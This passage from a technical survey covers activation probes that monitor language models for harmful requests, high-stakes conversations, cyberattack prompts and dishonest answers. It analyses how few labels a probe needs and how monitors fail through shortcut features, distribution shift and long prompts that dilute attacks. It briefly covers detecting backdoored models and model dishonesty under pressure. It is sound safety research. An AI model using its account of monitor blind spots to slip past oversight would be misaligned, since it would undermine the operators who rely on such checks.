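Suppose 95% of the polite messages are long and 95% of the rude ones are short, in both the training and the test set. A probe that detects only length gives every long message one score and every short message a lower one. Across all pairs of one polite and one rude message, it ranks 90.25% correctly and ties on 9.5%, which count half, so its AUROC is 0.95. Held-out testing, nested cross-validation and shuffled labels would not reveal that the probe detects length rather than politeness. A larger test set would only reduce the standard error.

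Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for the same problem in the image network ResNet-50, using the 148 concepts mentioned earlier. For "horse", they collected images without horses that the horse probe had misclassified as horses. They then fitted a second probe with these false positives as its positive class, so its training data contained no horses. Across all concepts, these second probes classified the original concept with an average accuracy of 74%, not far below the 81% of ordinary probes. The directions of the ordinary and second probes had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet".

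They conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original probe selected the false positives. Fitting a new probe to images that score high along one direction will tend to yield a similar direction. Some of the false positives may also contain features that horses share, such as a cow's legs and body.

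Their other evidence is more direct. Images generated to match the "car" direction contained roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose three measures to use alongside ordinary accuracy:

- **Hard accuracy** is accuracy on test images with a random new background. For logistic regression, it was 55%, compared with 83% on the unaltered images. For the difference of means, it was 54%, compared with 80%.
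- **Segmentation score** is the share of the positive contributions to a probe's score that comes from inside the object's outline. It was 0.16 for logistic regression and 0.23 for a probe trained on the outlines themselves.
- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the score changes when somebody flips an image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces the background. Every method scored above 0.9.

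Augmentation robustness is the least informative of these. It compares the change along the concept direction with the total change in the activation, and in thousands of dimensions even a random direction would score close to 1. Hard accuracy is more useful, but it depends on the cut-off. If new backgrounds lower all the scores by the same amount, accuracy can fall to 50% while the ranking stays perfect. AUROC on the altered images would show whether the ranking had failed too.

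Probes trained on text can rely on similar shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes correctly classified over 98% of held-out prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases exceeded 95% on most of the datasets, so the task hardly required a language model. The researchers then used GPT-4o to turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, such as a question about making bread instead of a bomb. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that scored 99.5% on one original test set correctly classified only 20.6% of these edited prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to 96.0% after GPT-4o also changed their phrasing, so the probe had evidently learned the phrasing typical of that dataset.

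An almost untrained network is a good test for such shortcuts because it can't yet represent harm. In the earliest checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, harmfulness directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out prompts from the training distribution. Each direction was a difference of means for one of seven kinds of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, fitted on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Even random weights turn different words into different vectors, so a direction can separate two datasets using words that are common in one and rare in the other. Replacing the vocabulary of the test prompts lowered some of the early AUROCs to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so other cues must have remained.

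The same problem affects probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In the dataset Noël examined, the test examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples are real user requests. The two kinds of text look different, so a direction built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

Noël also varied the wording of the prompts used to fit the directions and found, as Braun did with prompt types, that the directions changed a lot. For one wording, directions fitted on separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, but the average between different wordings was only 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 for three pairs of wordings. Four models is a small sample, but two other model families also gave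 correlations of both signs. A standard error computed from the test examples doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of wording. Noël therefore recommends fitting directions with many wordings and reporting all their scores.

### Harder negatives and shifted test sets

The evidence largely supports blaming these failures on the test sets rather than on AUROC itself, which only measures how well a probe ranks the examples it is tested on. If every rude message in the test set is as long as the polite ones, a length detector will score 0.5. When the harmless prompts kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones, the harmfulness directions from the untrained Olmo network scored near chance, and AUROC rose during training, as expected for a concept the model has to learn.

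Test data from another source can also expose problems. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained non-linear probes to predict harmful replies. On the WildGuard test set, their probes on Gemma-4-12B reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96, depending on how the training examples were prepared. A probe trained on WildGuard data and tested on another dataset, Aegis, scored only 0.31 on Gemma-4-12B, but 0.88 when the same method was used on Qwen3-4B. At 0.31, the probe usually ranked harmful replies below harmless ones, so a different cut-off wouldn't have helped.

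Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on new datasets, but measured accuracy rather than AUROC. One probe on Gemma-3-27B classified 99.4% of familiar prompts correctly but classified every prompt in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, as harmless. This is a serious failure for a filter with a fixed cut-off. It doesn't show whether the harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones, because each new dataset contained only one class. Scoring harmful and harmless prompts from the new datasets together would have shown this.

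A small test set can rule out a pure shortcut if it is hard. Suppose the politeness researcher collects ten short polite messages and ten long rude ones. A probe that detects only length would rank them almost exactly backwards, and even one that scored them at random would reach an AUROC of 0.9 only about once in a thousand tests. If her probe reaches 0.9, she can be confident that it has learned more than length, although the standard error of 0.074 leaves its exact AUROC uncertain.

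She can also compute AUROC separately for long and short messages, just as the control shuffled labels separately within each position. A simple baseline, such as a classifier that uses only word counts, shows how much of the AUROC is achievable without the model's activations. If the baseline reaches 0.95 and the probe reaches 0.97, the test set is so easy that it can't distinguish the two.

These checks only catch shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Editing examples can also introduce new shortcuts. In the Olmo tests, rephrasing the harmless prompts as well made the two classes differ in structure again, and the early AUROCs went back up. Negatives from several independent sources reduce this risk, because a shortcut that works for one source may fail for another. The lowest AUROC across those sources is more informative than the average, provided each source has enough examples that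 a low score is unlikely to be due to chance.

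## How held-out AUROC rises as labels are added

A learning curve plots held-out AUROC against the number of labels a probe was fitted on, so it shows how much AUROC is likely to rise with more labels. Its shape depends heavily on the concept. Label counts in this section include both positives and negatives unless stated otherwise, because most of the studies below count them together.

### Final level and half-gain size

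To draw a curve, the politeness researcher sets aside a fixed test set and fits probes on 10, 20, 40 and 80 of her remaining labels. Any one subset may be lucky, so she draws several at each size and averages their AUROCs. The curve usually climbs quickly and then flattens. Checkervarty describes this shape with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ),

where n is the number of labels, L is the AUROC at the bottom of the curve, U is the final level it is heading for, and k sets how steeply it climbs. The half-gain size is m. When n = m, the denominator is 2, so the probe has half of the gain from L to U.

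With L = 0.5, U = 0.95, m = 20 and k = 1, AUROC is 0.73 at 20 labels, 0.86 at 80 and 0.91 at 180. Raising m to 160 multiplies these label counts by eight, so the probe needs 640 labels to reach 0.86. At steepness k = 1, reaching 80% of the gain takes four times the half-gain size m, and reaching 90% takes nine times. At k = 2, these multiples fall to two and three.

A low final level and a large half-gain size have different remedies. If the curve has flattened at 0.75, more labels of the same sort will hardly raise it, so improving the probe requires different examples, another layer or another fitting method. More labels help when the curve is still well below its final level.

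A small half-gain size doesn't mean the probe's direction is accurate. In the earlier case with a noise ratio of 512 and a separation of 4, the half-gain size is about 31 labels per class, whereas reaching a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction takes 2,180 per class.

Online code length, which Voita and Titov proposed for probes in 2020, summarises the whole curve in one number. To compute it, one fits the probe on a small first batch of labels, uses it to predict the next batch, adds that batch to the training set and repeats. Each predicted label adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. A confident correct prediction therefore adds almost nothing, and a prediction with p = 0.5 adds one bit. A probe that learns early gets a short total code. The drawback for planning is that a slow climb to a high level can produce the same code length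 as a fast climb to a mediocre one.

### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

The most detailed measurements of half-gain sizes come from Checkervarty's study of October 2026, which covers three concepts that somebody might want to monitor:

- **High-stakes** is a property of the situation. A software agent that issues a tornado warning is in a high-stakes situation, and one that looks up last year's energy use is not.
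- **Harmful** is a property of the assistant's reply, and applies if following the reply could plausibly injure a person.
- **Instruction** also concerns the reply, and applies if it does what the user asked. In one sort of negative example, the user moves on to a second question and the assistant answers the first one again.

Each concept had four to six test sets drawn from different sources, for a total of 14 sets and 6,462 conversations. In all the instruction sets and three of the four harmful sets, each positive example shares its user message with a negative example, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance on those sets.

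Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general or a detailed prompt. The general prompt defined the concept and gave one example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty fitted probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, half positive and half negative, and repeated each fit on eight random draws. The main probe read layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. It scored every token with one linear map and averaged the scores, giving more weight to high-scoring tokens.

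The table shows the mean AUROC over each concept's test sets when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the conversations from the detailed prompt.

| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

All three probes end at about the same AUROC, but at 80 examples the instruction probe is 0.21 below its final value, while the other two are within 0.02 of theirs. Across all four generators, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 for high-stakes, 0.01 to 0.06 for harmful and 0.08 to 0.21 for instruction.

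Checkervarty repeated the experiment on three smaller models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-3.2-1B). Among curves that rose enough to fit, across all four models, the median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction. Differences between test sets, mostly between those for different concepts, accounted for 42 to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%.

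The medians are more reliable than any single estimate because each fit estimates four parameters from six or seven sizes. For a third of the curves, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. The claim that the generator hardly matters does not hold within the instruction sets, where the generator explained 22 to 25% of the variance, about as much as the test set did.

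Checkervarty tested 118 candidate measures for predicting a concept's half-gain size before any training examples are collected. Most were computed from the test sets' activations, and none was convincingly better than the average for the concept. The Fisher ratio, which resembles the square of the separation d′, had a rank correlation of only −0.18 with the half-gain size, so good separation between classes did not reliably mean that a few generated examples would be enough. One likely reason is that the generated examples don't match the test conversations, a mismatch that can't be measured from the test conversations alone.

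The source of the examples had a clearer effect on the final AUROC. Instruction probes trained on conversations from the general prompt averaged 0.71 at 590 examples, while those trained on 300 real conversations reached 0.97. When Claude Opus 5 read examples from six of the test sets and wrote five prompts for each, the choice of prompt changed the final AUROC by as much as 0.23. For prompts that stayed close to a given test set, the half-gain sizes were within a factor of about 1.2 of each other.

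Learning curves can also cross, so the generator that does best in a small pilot may not be the best choice for a larger training set. On instruction, 80 examples from Llama-3.3-70B gave an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.72 for 80 from DeepSeek. At 590 examples the order was reversed, with 0.88 for Llama and 0.93 for DeepSeek.

### The coverage test

Instruction might need more labels because it is harder to detect, or because its examples have to cover six kinds of conversation instead of four. Checkervarty separated these explanations by marking every training example with the test set it was written for. For each test set, the experiment compared three learning curves, from training on only the matching examples, on the whole mixed set, and on the mixed set without the matching examples.

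The multiplier R is the half-gain size for a mixed set of conversations divided by the half-gain size for a set of the matching kind. R should usually lie between 1, if the kinds are interchangeable, and the number of kinds, if other kinds don't help the probe at all. For example, if a mixed set has six equal parts and only the matching part helps, it would need about six times as many examples as a set of the matching kind. A simpler statistic, the transfer AUROC T, comes from training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others.

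Checkervarty ran the test separately on generated and real conversations. The table gives medians, so R is not exactly the ratio of the two columns before it.

| Concept and source | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixed set | R | Gain kept without the matching kind | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
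| Harmful, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

For a single kind of conversation, the half-gain size was 7 to 17 examples for every concept. The concepts differ mainly in how well examples from one kind of conversation substitute for examples from another. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for 79% of the extra examples needed for the instruction concept with generated conversations and 66% with real ones.

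People use one phrase, "not following the instruction", for several failures that may have little in common in the model's activations. A probe that has learned to recognise an unjustified refusal has learned little about replies that contradict a document, whereas one that has learned to recognise a high-stakes medical record also recognises a high-stakes chat. The number of kinds isn't the main reason for the difference between concepts, since harmful and high-stakes have four kinds each but behave differently.

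Within every concept, the difference-of-means directions for separate kinds of conversation were nearly at right angles to each other. The high-stakes directions still ranked generated examples of the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for instruction. Low agreement between directions therefore doesn't show that a monitor needs separate labels for each kind. On real conversations, however, the difference of means transferred about equally poorly for all three concepts, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63, and only the trained probe showed the contrast between concepts.

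These results qualify the common advice to label many kinds of data rather than many examples of each kind. For the instruction concept, both the number of kinds and the number of examples per kind matter, because no kind can replace another. For the high-stakes concept, examples of one kind already produce most of the gain in held-out AUROC.

### Estimating the multiplier from transfer

Fitting three learning curves for every test set is expensive, so Checkervarty suggests estimating the multiplier from the transfer AUROC:

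R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds of conversation. If T = 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R = 1. If T = 0.5, a probe trained on one kind is useless on the others and R = K. The formula is a straight line between these two points.

For harmful replies, K = 4 and T = 0.75 on real examples, so

R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 2.5.

The half-gain size for a single kind was about 9 examples, so the estimate for the mixed set is 2.5 × 9, or about 22. The measured value was 20. These are half-gain sizes, so a probe would need several times as many examples to get close to its final level.

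The formula fits individual test sets less well. Its estimate of R was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and on 8 of 13 with generated ones. For the test set in which the assistant answers the previous question again, the formula gave 3.1 for generated examples, but the measured multiplier was 32. A value above six means that the other kinds both diluted the training set and pulled the probe toward a direction that worked badly on that test set.

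An even cruder rule, R = 2.5 for every test set whatever its transfer, would have done nearly as well. It comes within a factor of two on 11 of 14 test sets with real examples and 7 of 13 with generated ones. Although that constant was chosen with the results in hand, its accuracy suggests that the formula adds little precision for a single test set. Within the instruction sets, T had almost no correlation with the half-gain size. T did put the three concepts in the right order, and Checkervarty recommends using it for that purpose.

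Three concepts are a small sample for a general rule, and one author ran all the experiments with one type of linear probe. The ordering stayed the same when the model, generator and prompt changed, so it is probably real for these concepts. A new concept needs its own measurement of T, and the figure of 7 to 17 examples per kind may not apply to it.

### Curves for financial text and answer correctness

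A study of company reports found a slower climb. In Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the concepts were environmental, social and governance content, which investors use to judge companies. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each. The probe combined a separate linear classifier for nearly every layer, and the researchers fitted it on 100 to 1,000 sentences from four language models and tested it on 500 others. Averaged over the four models, the accuracies were:

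| Concept | 100 labels | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 91% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Social | 86% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Governance | 81% | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 labels added about 4 percentage points, half of them by 250 labels. Each further doubling added about one point, so the curves had not clearly levelled off. The starting point for governance is also less impressive than it looks, because only about a quarter of the sentences concern governance and a classifier that always answered "no" would be right nearly three quarters of the time.

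The curves plot accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from a better cut-off rather than better ranking. Hazenoot and colleagues also compared the linear probe with concept vectors from a recursive feature machine, the nonlinear method behind xRFM. With 100 labels, the probe matched the accuracy of the recursive feature machine's vectors fitted on 1,000 labels in seven of the 12 combinations of model and concept. With 250 labels, it did so in nine.

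*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) plots AUROC against the number of labelled questions for a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a trivia question correctly. The probe's direction is the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, taken at the last token of the question, before the model answered. About 160 questions gave robust performance, and 2,560 matched the full training set of 48,540. The final AUROC on trivia was 0.73 to 0.83 across six models, so the extra 46,000 labels could not make up for the limited information in a single direction.

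The same directions scored near chance on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, however many trivia questions were used to find them. Because adding labels produced no gain, the curve has no meaningful half-gain size. This suggests that the problem was using labels from the wrong task, although Vera's probes, which were trained on maths problems, did not do well for Mistral-7B either.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the small number of labels needed as strong evidence that the model represents correctness linearly. They reason that a difference of means would need many more examples if the signal lay along a complicated curve. This seems doubtful, because the error of a difference of means shrinks at the same rate whatever the shape of the classes, and a curved arrangement would mainly lower the final AUROC. AUROC could therefore level off early at 0.8 even if the model held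 a good deal of nonlinear information that the probe can't use.

According to Checkervarty, Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that truthfulness probes were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. Those probes were trained on several datasets together, so each used more than 10 examples in total, and adding datasets continued to improve them. This fits a half-gain size of around 10 examples for each kind of data.

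The label counts in all the recent curves leave out the labels used to choose settings. Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 labelled real conversations per concept to decide when to stop training, even for the probes fitted on ten generated examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose each model's layer using a separate set of 10,000 questions. Hazenoot and colleagues compared prompts for the probe by cross-validation over all 2,000 sentences. A researcher with only 100 labels must make these choices in advance or with those same 100, and her AUROC would probably be somewhat lower than the curves suggest.

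### Few positives and many negatives

For rare behaviour, the number of positives is a better measure than the total number of labels, because nearly all the labels can be negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes with 1 to 10 positives. They fixed the probe's settings beforehand, reasoning that anyone with so few positives would have none to spare for tuning. A workshop version appeared in 2025 as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

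One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 340 honest answers as negatives. It used MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. In both tasks, the comparison training set and the test set each had as many negatives as positives.

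The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall here is the share of positives a probe catches when its cut-off allows false alarms on 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
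| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The gains in AUROC are close to what the noise formula predicts for a difference-of-means probe. With ρ = 24, d′ = 2 and five positives, the formula predicts that going from five negatives to an unlimited number raises AUROC from 0.72 to 0.78. With 100 positives, the same step adds only 0.01. Most of the tested probes used other fitting methods, so the match may be partly coincidental.

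The advantage mostly disappeared on spam from another source. When the email probes scored text messages, using all the negatives changed AUROC by +0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and by −0.011 with 50 to 150, and recall fell in both cases. The thousands of extra negatives were all emails, so they helped the probes recognise ordinary email but did little to help them recognise ordinary text messages. Selecting the five best types out of 13 also somewhat inflates the results, since a researcher with three positives couldn't tell which types those were.

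Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam from the few real examples. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Tripling was best when averaged over all 13 types. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, particularly when there were very few real examples.

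Two things probably go wrong as the generated share grows. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and near-copies do little to reduce sampling noise. The generated emails also share a style, which shifts the average positive example away from real spam. Probes that compare a new text with the average of each class got much worse, which is consistent with such a shift. Spam is also a favourable case, because language models are trained on thousands of examples of it. If a researcher has only three instances of an unfamiliar kind of deception, the model may not be able to generate a realistic fourth, and the researcher may not be able to recognise one.

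Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positives. In the Qwen3 family, the trend was clearest with 1 to 10 positives, although on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer examples. In Checkervarty's experiments, 10 of 18 curves on the smaller models were still rising at 590 examples, compared with 2 of 12 on the 27-billion-parameter model. The choice of model explained only 1 to 2% of the variance in half-gain size, far less than the concept did.

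The smallest possible set is one positive and one negative. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a single contrast pair to detect models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Under the formulas, one pair gives a direction with a cosine of 0.5 if ρ is 3, and at a separation of 4 that gives an AUROC of 0.92. But researchers had installed these backdoors deliberately, which may have separated the model's two states unusually far. With a ρ of 24 and a separation of 2, one pair would give an AUROC of only 0.61.

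### Sparse autoencoder features and task prompts

A probe might need fewer labels if another method had already narrowed down the candidate directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on unlabelled activations to reconstruct each one as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If one of those features already corresponds to rudeness, labels are needed only to identify it.

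Identifying the feature that matches the concept is difficult with few labels. The autoencoder that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for Gemma-2-9b has 16,384 features. With five positives and five negatives, a feature unrelated to the concept has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every positive above every negative. If all the features were unrelated and varied independently, about 65 would rank the examples perfectly. Most features are zero on most tokens, so fewer will do so in practice, but the problem remains. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore kept the 1,024 features whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted a probe on those. This is safer than choosing one feature, but it gives up much of the hoped-for reduction in labels.

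Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder probes in 2025 on more than 100 datasets, including with scarce labels. The autoencoder probes beat good ordinary probes on some datasets, but not consistently. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, however, they continued to improve when generated positives outnumbered real ones by ten or twenty to one. The evidence so far doesn't justify training an autoencoder just to save labels, though an existing one takes little effort to try.

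Adding a task prompt looks more promising. The researcher wraps each text in a description of the concept and a question, such as whether the message is rude, and probes the activations the model computes for the whole prompt. This makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at the last token. Tillman and Mossing found in 2025 that this made probes more data-efficient, and recommended it where the extra computation is practical. The model has to process every text again inside the prompt, whereas an ordinary probe reads activations the model has already computed.

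Hazenoot and colleagues measured how prompt wording affects accuracy, but only with 1,000 training labels. Across seven prompts for governance, including the bare sentence, the accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3 to 5 percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 labels added 5 to 6 points for the same concept. A good prompt may therefore improve accuracy as much as having several times as many labels, but some of the variation between prompts is due to chance, because each accuracy was measured on only 500 test sentences.

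A researcher can also ask the model the question and use its answer directly, without any training labels. For environmental content, ranking sentences by the probability of "yes" over "no" gave an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for probes fitted on 1,000 labels. For governance, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 for the models' answers and about 0.90 to 0.91 for the probes. The probes' advantage was larger in accuracy than in AUROC, because the models' natural cut-off between "yes" and "no" was often poor. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.97 on environmental content but an accuracy of only 86%, so some of its errors came from the cut-off. A researcher could improve the cut-off with a few dozen labels, without fitting a direction.

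## When a probe fitted on few labels can be trusted for monitoring

A monitor flags conversations, so it needs a cut-off as well as a good ranking. Its operator has to know the false-alarm rate (the share of negatives that score above the cut-off) and the recall (the share of positives that do). Both figures have to hold for real traffic, which usually differs from the training examples.

### Recall at a low false-alarm rate

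Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains what the operator is looking for, and a probe has a recall of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million conversations, the probe flags 80 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, or about 10,000, so only one alarm in 126 is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

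AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, while a monitor for something rare can use only the highest ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with separation d′ has a recall of

Φ(d′ − z),

where z is 2.33 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The table applies this to the earlier example with a noise ratio of 512 and a separation of 4 along the true direction.

| Labels per class | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
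|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.80 | 13% | 3% |
| 171 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 512 | 0.98 | 69% | 40% |
| 2,180 | 0.995 | 90% | 69% |

Increasing the labels per class from 171 to 2,180 adds little to the AUROC but raises recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 37% to 90%. A learning curve for AUROC can therefore look almost flat while the probe is still far from good enough to monitor a rare concept.

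### Setting a cut-off and testing it

When the concept is rare, setting the cut-off takes almost no labels. Unlabelled traffic is then almost all negative, so the operator can score 100,000 recent conversations and choose the score that 1% of them exceed. In the example, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.99%. Setting the cut-off from ten labelled negatives is much less reliable. If the operator uses the highest score among n labelled negatives, the expected false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for ten. With 99 negatives the expected rate is 1%, but the actual rate would be above 3% about one time in twenty.

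Testing the monitor takes more labels than fitting the probe. A rate p measured on n independent examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a false-alarm rate of 1% and 1,000 negatives, this is 0.3 percentage points, about a third of the rate. Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate takes about 9,900 negatives. If none of n negatives triggers an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so confirming a rate below 0.008% would take about 37,500 negatives with no false alarms.

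Recall has to be measured on positives, which are harder to find. With 10 test positives, a recall of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.13, and catching 8 of the 10 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.94. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 64 positives, none of which can come from the training set. A probe fitted on ten positives may therefore need about six times as many for testing. Finding 64 positives in random traffic would mean labelling about 640,000 conversations. Labelling only the flagged conversations takes far less work, but it measures only the share of alarms that are real, because nobody checks the unflagged conversations for positives the probe missed.

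*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* fitted probes on 3,175 examples to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and used 33,132 harmless short prompts just to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic. With that many prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. The paper's test on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity was much less precise. Every false-alarm rate it reports for that test is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests about 61 conversations. The preferred probe's rate of 11% would then have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

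They chose each cut-off on validation data by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, this would mean accepting up to 1,000 false alarms to catch one more attack. That might be reasonable if each alarm only triggers a quick second check, but not if each alarm blocks a user.

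### Synthetic examples plus a few real ones

A probe needs fewer real labels if it has first been trained on synthetic examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 high-stakes and low-stakes messages in four languages and several tones, and fitted probes to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical records, tool use and prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

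The mean AUROC was 0.916. A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse, so the probes had learned more than a list of alarming words. A single word could still cause an error. A question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery was classified as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A recall this low is expected, since the bell-curve formula predicts 35% for an AUROC of 0.916. The true recall may be even lower, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes.

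They also continued training the probes on labelled examples from the sources used for testing. Adding 32 of these, half of them high-stakes, improved the AUROC. With more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model, a version of Llama-3.3-70B that received written instructions instead of training. When there were few real examples, a probe trained only on those did much worse than one first trained on the synthetic set, and synthetic data still helped when there were 256 real examples. So with tens of real labels, adjusting a probe trained on synthetic data looks better than fitting a new one. However, these comparisons used AUROC, so they don't show how much the extra labels improved recall at a low false-alarm rate.

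Probes that take a plain average over tokens worked best with small training sets. More flexible probes, which learn to weight some tokens more than others, overtook them only with more data.

### Using the probe as a first filter

McKenzie and colleagues propose using a probe as a first filter that sends some conversations to a more expensive monitor. They suggest that false-alarm rates of 20 to 40% could be acceptable. By the bell-curve formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.916 would keep 87% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and 96% at 40%. The second monitor would then read a fifth to two fifths of the traffic, which cuts its cost by a factor of 2.5 to 5. That saving is modest considering that the probe is about a million times cheaper than a language-model monitor.

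In their experiments, McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a second monitor and averaged the two scores. This suits their test sets, which were half positive, because the probe is least certain near the median. If only one conversation in 10,000 is positive, the median conversation is almost certainly harmless, and the second monitor should get the highest-scoring ones instead. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend their selection rule for deployment either.

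The Gemini researchers set two cut-offs on the probe's score. The probe classified prompts that scored below the lower cut-off or above the upper one, and a language model classified the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

A second monitor that checks only the conversations the probe flags can remove false alarms, but it can't recover positives the probe misses. It may also remove fewer false alarms than its own test results suggest, because the harmless conversations that fool the probe are probably harder than average for a language model too.

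### Traffic that the labels don't cover

A probe can do well in a test on familiar traffic and still miss nearly every positive in another kind of traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the hardest shift was from short prompts to long ones averaging over 900,000 tokens. The researchers placed harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The table compares five probes, all fitted on short prompts except the one in the fourth row.

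| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long traffic | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Linear, highest running average | 2% | 14% | 75% |
| Attention, a learned weighted average | 88% | 0% | 3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window counts | 3% | 1% | 11% |

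Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes an attack in a long prompt. A 1,000-token harmful request makes up about a tenth of a percent of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average. Taking the highest running average avoids dilution, but it gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to exceed the cut-off by accident. Adding more short examples wouldn't fix either problem, but training on long prompts did. It took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts.

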